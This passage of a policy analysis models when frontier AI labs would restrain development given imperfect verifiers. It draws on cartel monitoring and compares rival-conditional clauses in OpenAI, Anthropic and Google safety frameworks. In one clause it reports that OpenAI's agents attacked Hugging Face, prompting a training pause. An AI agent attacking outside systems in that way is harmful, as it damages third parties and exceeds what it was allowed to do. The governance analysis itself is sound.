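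Now a verifier inspects B and issues a certificate if B seems to be complying. It certifies 90 per cent of labs that comply and 20 per cent of labs that don't. Out of 200 labs like B, 100 comply. The verifier certifies 90 of those and 20 of the other 100, so 90 of the 110 certified labs comply, or 82 per cent, which is enough for A to restrain itself. If the verifier instead certifies 60 per cent of the labs that don't comply, 90 of the 150 certified labs comply, or 60 per cent, and A still races.

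A verifier that wrongly certifies more than 45 per cent of non-compliant labs can't change A's decision. A more suspicious lab needs a stricter verifier. If A initially gives B a one in four chance of complying, even the better verifier's certificate raises that estimate to only 60 per cent.

Additional rivals make the test harder. Suppose A has three rivals, all certified by the better verifier, and A's restraint is wasted if any of them races. If each independently has an 82 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is about 55 per cent, so A races. A would hold back only if the verifier certified no more than about 13 per cent of labs that don't comply.

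B also has to know that A is complying, and each has to know that the other knows. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it helped to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate. A verifier could help establish common knowledge of compliance by publishing all the labs' certificates at once.

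### When racing alone pays best

Suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first lab to automate AI research could keep its lead. A's expected payoff from racing is then 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* it expects from restraint, whatever A believes about B. Even a certificate that is never wrong doesn't help, because A gets 5 by racing against a lab that restrains and only 4 by joining it. Cartel members considering a secret discount were in the same position.

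A penalty for being refused a certificate can change this. If A is sure that B will show restraint, A gains 1 by racing. The better verifier refuses a certificate to 80 per cent of labs that race and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of labs that comply, so racing raises A's chance of being refused by 70 percentage points. To deter A from racing, the penalty for each refusal must therefore exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If A is only 82 per cent sure that B will show restraint, racing is more tempting and the penalty must exceed about 1.7.

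Repeated dealings can also sustain restraint. Suppose the labs face the same choice every year, and each will race forever once it learns that the other has raced. If A races, it gains 1 this year and, once found out, loses 2 in every later year. If the other lab always finds out, A should show restraint as long as it values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. If the other lab finds out only 80 per cent of the time, and there are no false alarms, that threshold rises to about 38 per cent.

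But this depends on the race still being open next year. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this year's race will permanently decide who leads, it can value next year's payoff at no more than 30 per cent of this year's, so it races. The threat of future retaliation is therefore weakest when labs think a decisive advance is near. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

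Nobody knows the labs' real payoffs, but labs sometimes hold back without any assurance that rivals will do the same. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns.

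The two-week pause is weak evidence about longer ones, because it was a small sacrifice and OpenAI had its own security to repair. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the time that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries".

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Three leading labs have written their rivals' conduct into their own safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the full clause, which sets these conditions:

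- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism within a day (Fortune, 2025), but it has lasted. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework but was still applying it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills.

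Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace. Anthropic therefore makes some commitments conditional on evidence about competitors.

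Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no comparable promise to match its rivals. Google may take rivals' models into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a similarly capable model with few protections is publicly available.

| Lab | Condition | Consequence | Evidence the lab needs | If the evidence is unclear |
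|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, within limits | Rigorous confirmation | It keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic | All competitors with a "highly capable" model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic matches or exceeds their risk reduction, and delays development if necessary | "Strong evidence" | The commitment doesn't apply |
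| Anthropic | No competitor will soon have such a model | Anthropic delays as needed until it can make a strong safety argument itself, or loses its lead | "Clear evidence" | The commitment doesn't apply |
| Google | A public model is as capable and has weaker protections | Google may count its own release as less risky, or accept lower security | No set standard | Google uses its judgment |

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one linked to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay anything in the meantime.

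Anthropic's promise to match its competitors resembles the two-lab game with the original payoffs, because Anthropic will restrain itself if it has good evidence that the others will too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Holden Karnofsky, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. A commenter on the post objected that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. A published condition gives rivals clearer notice than a right to revise the promise later, because they can see what evidence would bind Anthropic.

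### How would a lab know what a rival had done?

None of the three labs has named a verifier whose report would settle the question. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply, and will have to use its best judgment. Even after it finds that all its competitors have strong protections, it promises only its "best efforts" to assess how strong they are.

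OpenAI doesn't explain what rigorous confirmation involves. For ordinary release decisions, its internal safety advisers may also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, using public evidence of those companies' safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this practice, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without anyone formally lowering a standard.

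Part of Google's comparison is easy to make, since anyone can test a public model's abilities and its resistance to misuse. But Google also compares how well companies protect their model weights, which an outsider can't see by using the product. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, the company recommends very strong security but insists that the whole field must adopt it. A verifier with access to several labs could establish whether the field had done so.

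Anthropic would prefer third parties, probably backed by governments, to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily in the meantime. So at least one lab says it wants a verifier. But *strong evidence* is a vague trigger, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the labs' frameworks as having "weak teeth" and finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

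If a verifier showed that a rival lab had weak safeguards, OpenAI would have some of the proof it needs to lower its own, and Anthropic would lose the evidence that binds it to match its competitors. A favorable report on every lab would bind Anthropic to match them and remove OpenAI's excuse for lowering its safeguards. Reports on only some of the labs would have much less effect, because Anthropic's condition for matching competitors covers all the relevant ones.

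A verifier also needs an agreed limit to check, and the labs have no common limit on how capable a model may become. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action by labs with government help in monitoring and coordination. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared standards.

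*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki has suggested perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Labs could compare scores if they used the same text and kept it out of training, but they would still have to agree on a limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree. The peroxide cartel ended when its members could not agree on quotas, even though AC-Treuhand was monitoring sales.

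### Five responses to a bad report

If a verifier finds that a lab has broken a shared rule by starting a training run before its safeguards were ready, someone then has to act on the finding.

| Response | Effect on lab B | Cartel counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private correction | Management or the board must fix the problem | Corrections after an audit, though the other members usually learned the result | Rivals may go on trusting a lab that broke the rule |
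| Notice to rivals | They may stop restraining themselves | AC-Treuhand's deviation tables | Can start a race |
| Publication | Customers, staff and investors may object | None, since cartels had to hide | May expose secrets or a flaw that attackers can use |
| Action by a regulator | A fine, an order or a ban on release | None within the cartel, where a report to the authorities usually ended it | Needs a law, and often takes time |
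| Loss of insurance or contracts | Higher costs and lost sales | Partly, since members over quota gave up customers | Insurers and buyers must care about the finding |

Private correction is the mildest response and the one labs accept most readily. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before a report is final. They propose sending the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and giving outsiders a summary or redacted version. Rival labs would not receive the full report, so they would have to rely on the summary, which might leave out what they most need to know.

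Anthropic's rules for handling breaches reported by its staff show how much discretion a company can keep. If Anthropic substantiates a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Outside reviewers of its risk reports, by contrast, may publish criticism of the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic must commission such a review only if the risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one.

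Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It may also consider telling other outside organizations. This would give a rival little assurance, because Google decides whether the risk is serious enough to report.

When a lab gains most by racing while the others hold back, regulators, insurers and customers can supply the penalty needed to deter it, and can direct that penalty at the lab that broke the rule. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require AI audits from their suppliers, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense. They also propose that governments require frontier labs to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer liable for a disaster would have a financial reason to read the audit.

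These penalties have to be large compared with what a lab gains by racing. If lab B expects to earn $2 billion from an early launch and has an 80 per cent chance of losing a government contract worth $500 million in profit, its expected loss is only $400 million, so it launches anyway. A regulator that can stop the launch removes the gain. The European Commission can already do this in the EU market, but it could not undo the training run.

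### Could telling rivals start a race?

With the original payoffs, a verifier's report could easily change what labs do. If the better verifier refuses lab B a certificate, the chance that B is complying falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent, and A races. This protects A if B is racing. But the verifier also refuses one in ten compliant labs. If four labs all comply, the chance that it wrongly refuses at least one of them is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴), and the others may then start a race that none of the four wanted.

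A second, independent inspection before anyone tells the rivals would make false alarms rarer. If a lab can pass on either attempt, only 1 per cent of compliant labs fail both, and the risk of a false alarm among the four labs falls to about 4 per cent. However, the share of racing labs that get a certificate rises from 20 to 36 per cent. A lab with a certificate then has a 73 per cent chance of being compliant. That is enough to reassure a lab with one rival, but not a lab that must trust all three of its rivals.

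The second inspection also takes time, and a lab that is racing can use that time to pull ahead. The verifier could ask such a lab to stop the disputed run at once, while the other labs keep holding back. If it refused, the other labs would hear about it immediately. An honest lab would lose a few weeks but avoid setting off a race by mistake.

AC-Treuhand told its cartel clients about every deviation without starting a price war each time, partly because members that exceeded their quotas could compensate the others. A lab can't give back what it learned from a training run. But it could delay its next run by the amount of time it had gained, and rivals could ask for that delay instead of racing. Any such agreement would also have to comply with competition law.

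### Labs outside the arrangement

All of this assumes that the inspected labs are the ones that matter. A foreign developer, or one that publishes its model weights for anyone to download, may refuse inspection and overtake the labs that accept it. When Anthropic and OpenAI moved toward a slower pace in September 2026, Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

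Suppose that joint restraint in the two-lab game is worth 4 if outsiders stay behind but only 1 if they take the lead, while the other payoffs stay the same. If A is certain that B will restrain, A should restrain only if the chance of outsiders taking the lead is below one in three. If a certificate makes A 82 per cent sure of B, that chance has to be below about 19 per cent. Above one in three, even a perfect report on B would not make restraint the better choice for A.

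The existing clauses also let labs weaken their safeguards in response to outsiders. OpenAI must remain more protective than the developer it is responding to, but if that developer has published a powerful model with no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet this requirement. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by its separate condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google's framework likewise allows it to accept weaker security when other public models are just as capable and less secure.

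Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and hope that domestic limits could later grow into international ones.

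Their argument is strongest for developers that are close behind. A lab that is a year behind can keep learning from models that American companies have already released, so a pause would do little to stop it from catching up. It would lose that help once it caught up. During a pause, an outsider might therefore take longer to gain the lead than the original gap suggests, unless it can make the same advances on its own.

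That gives participating labs some room to hold back for a limited time. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead allows for this, because the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A group of labs could adopt a similar rule and ask the verifier to track outsiders as well as members. The verifier could test any model outsiders release, but it would have to estimate what they had not released.
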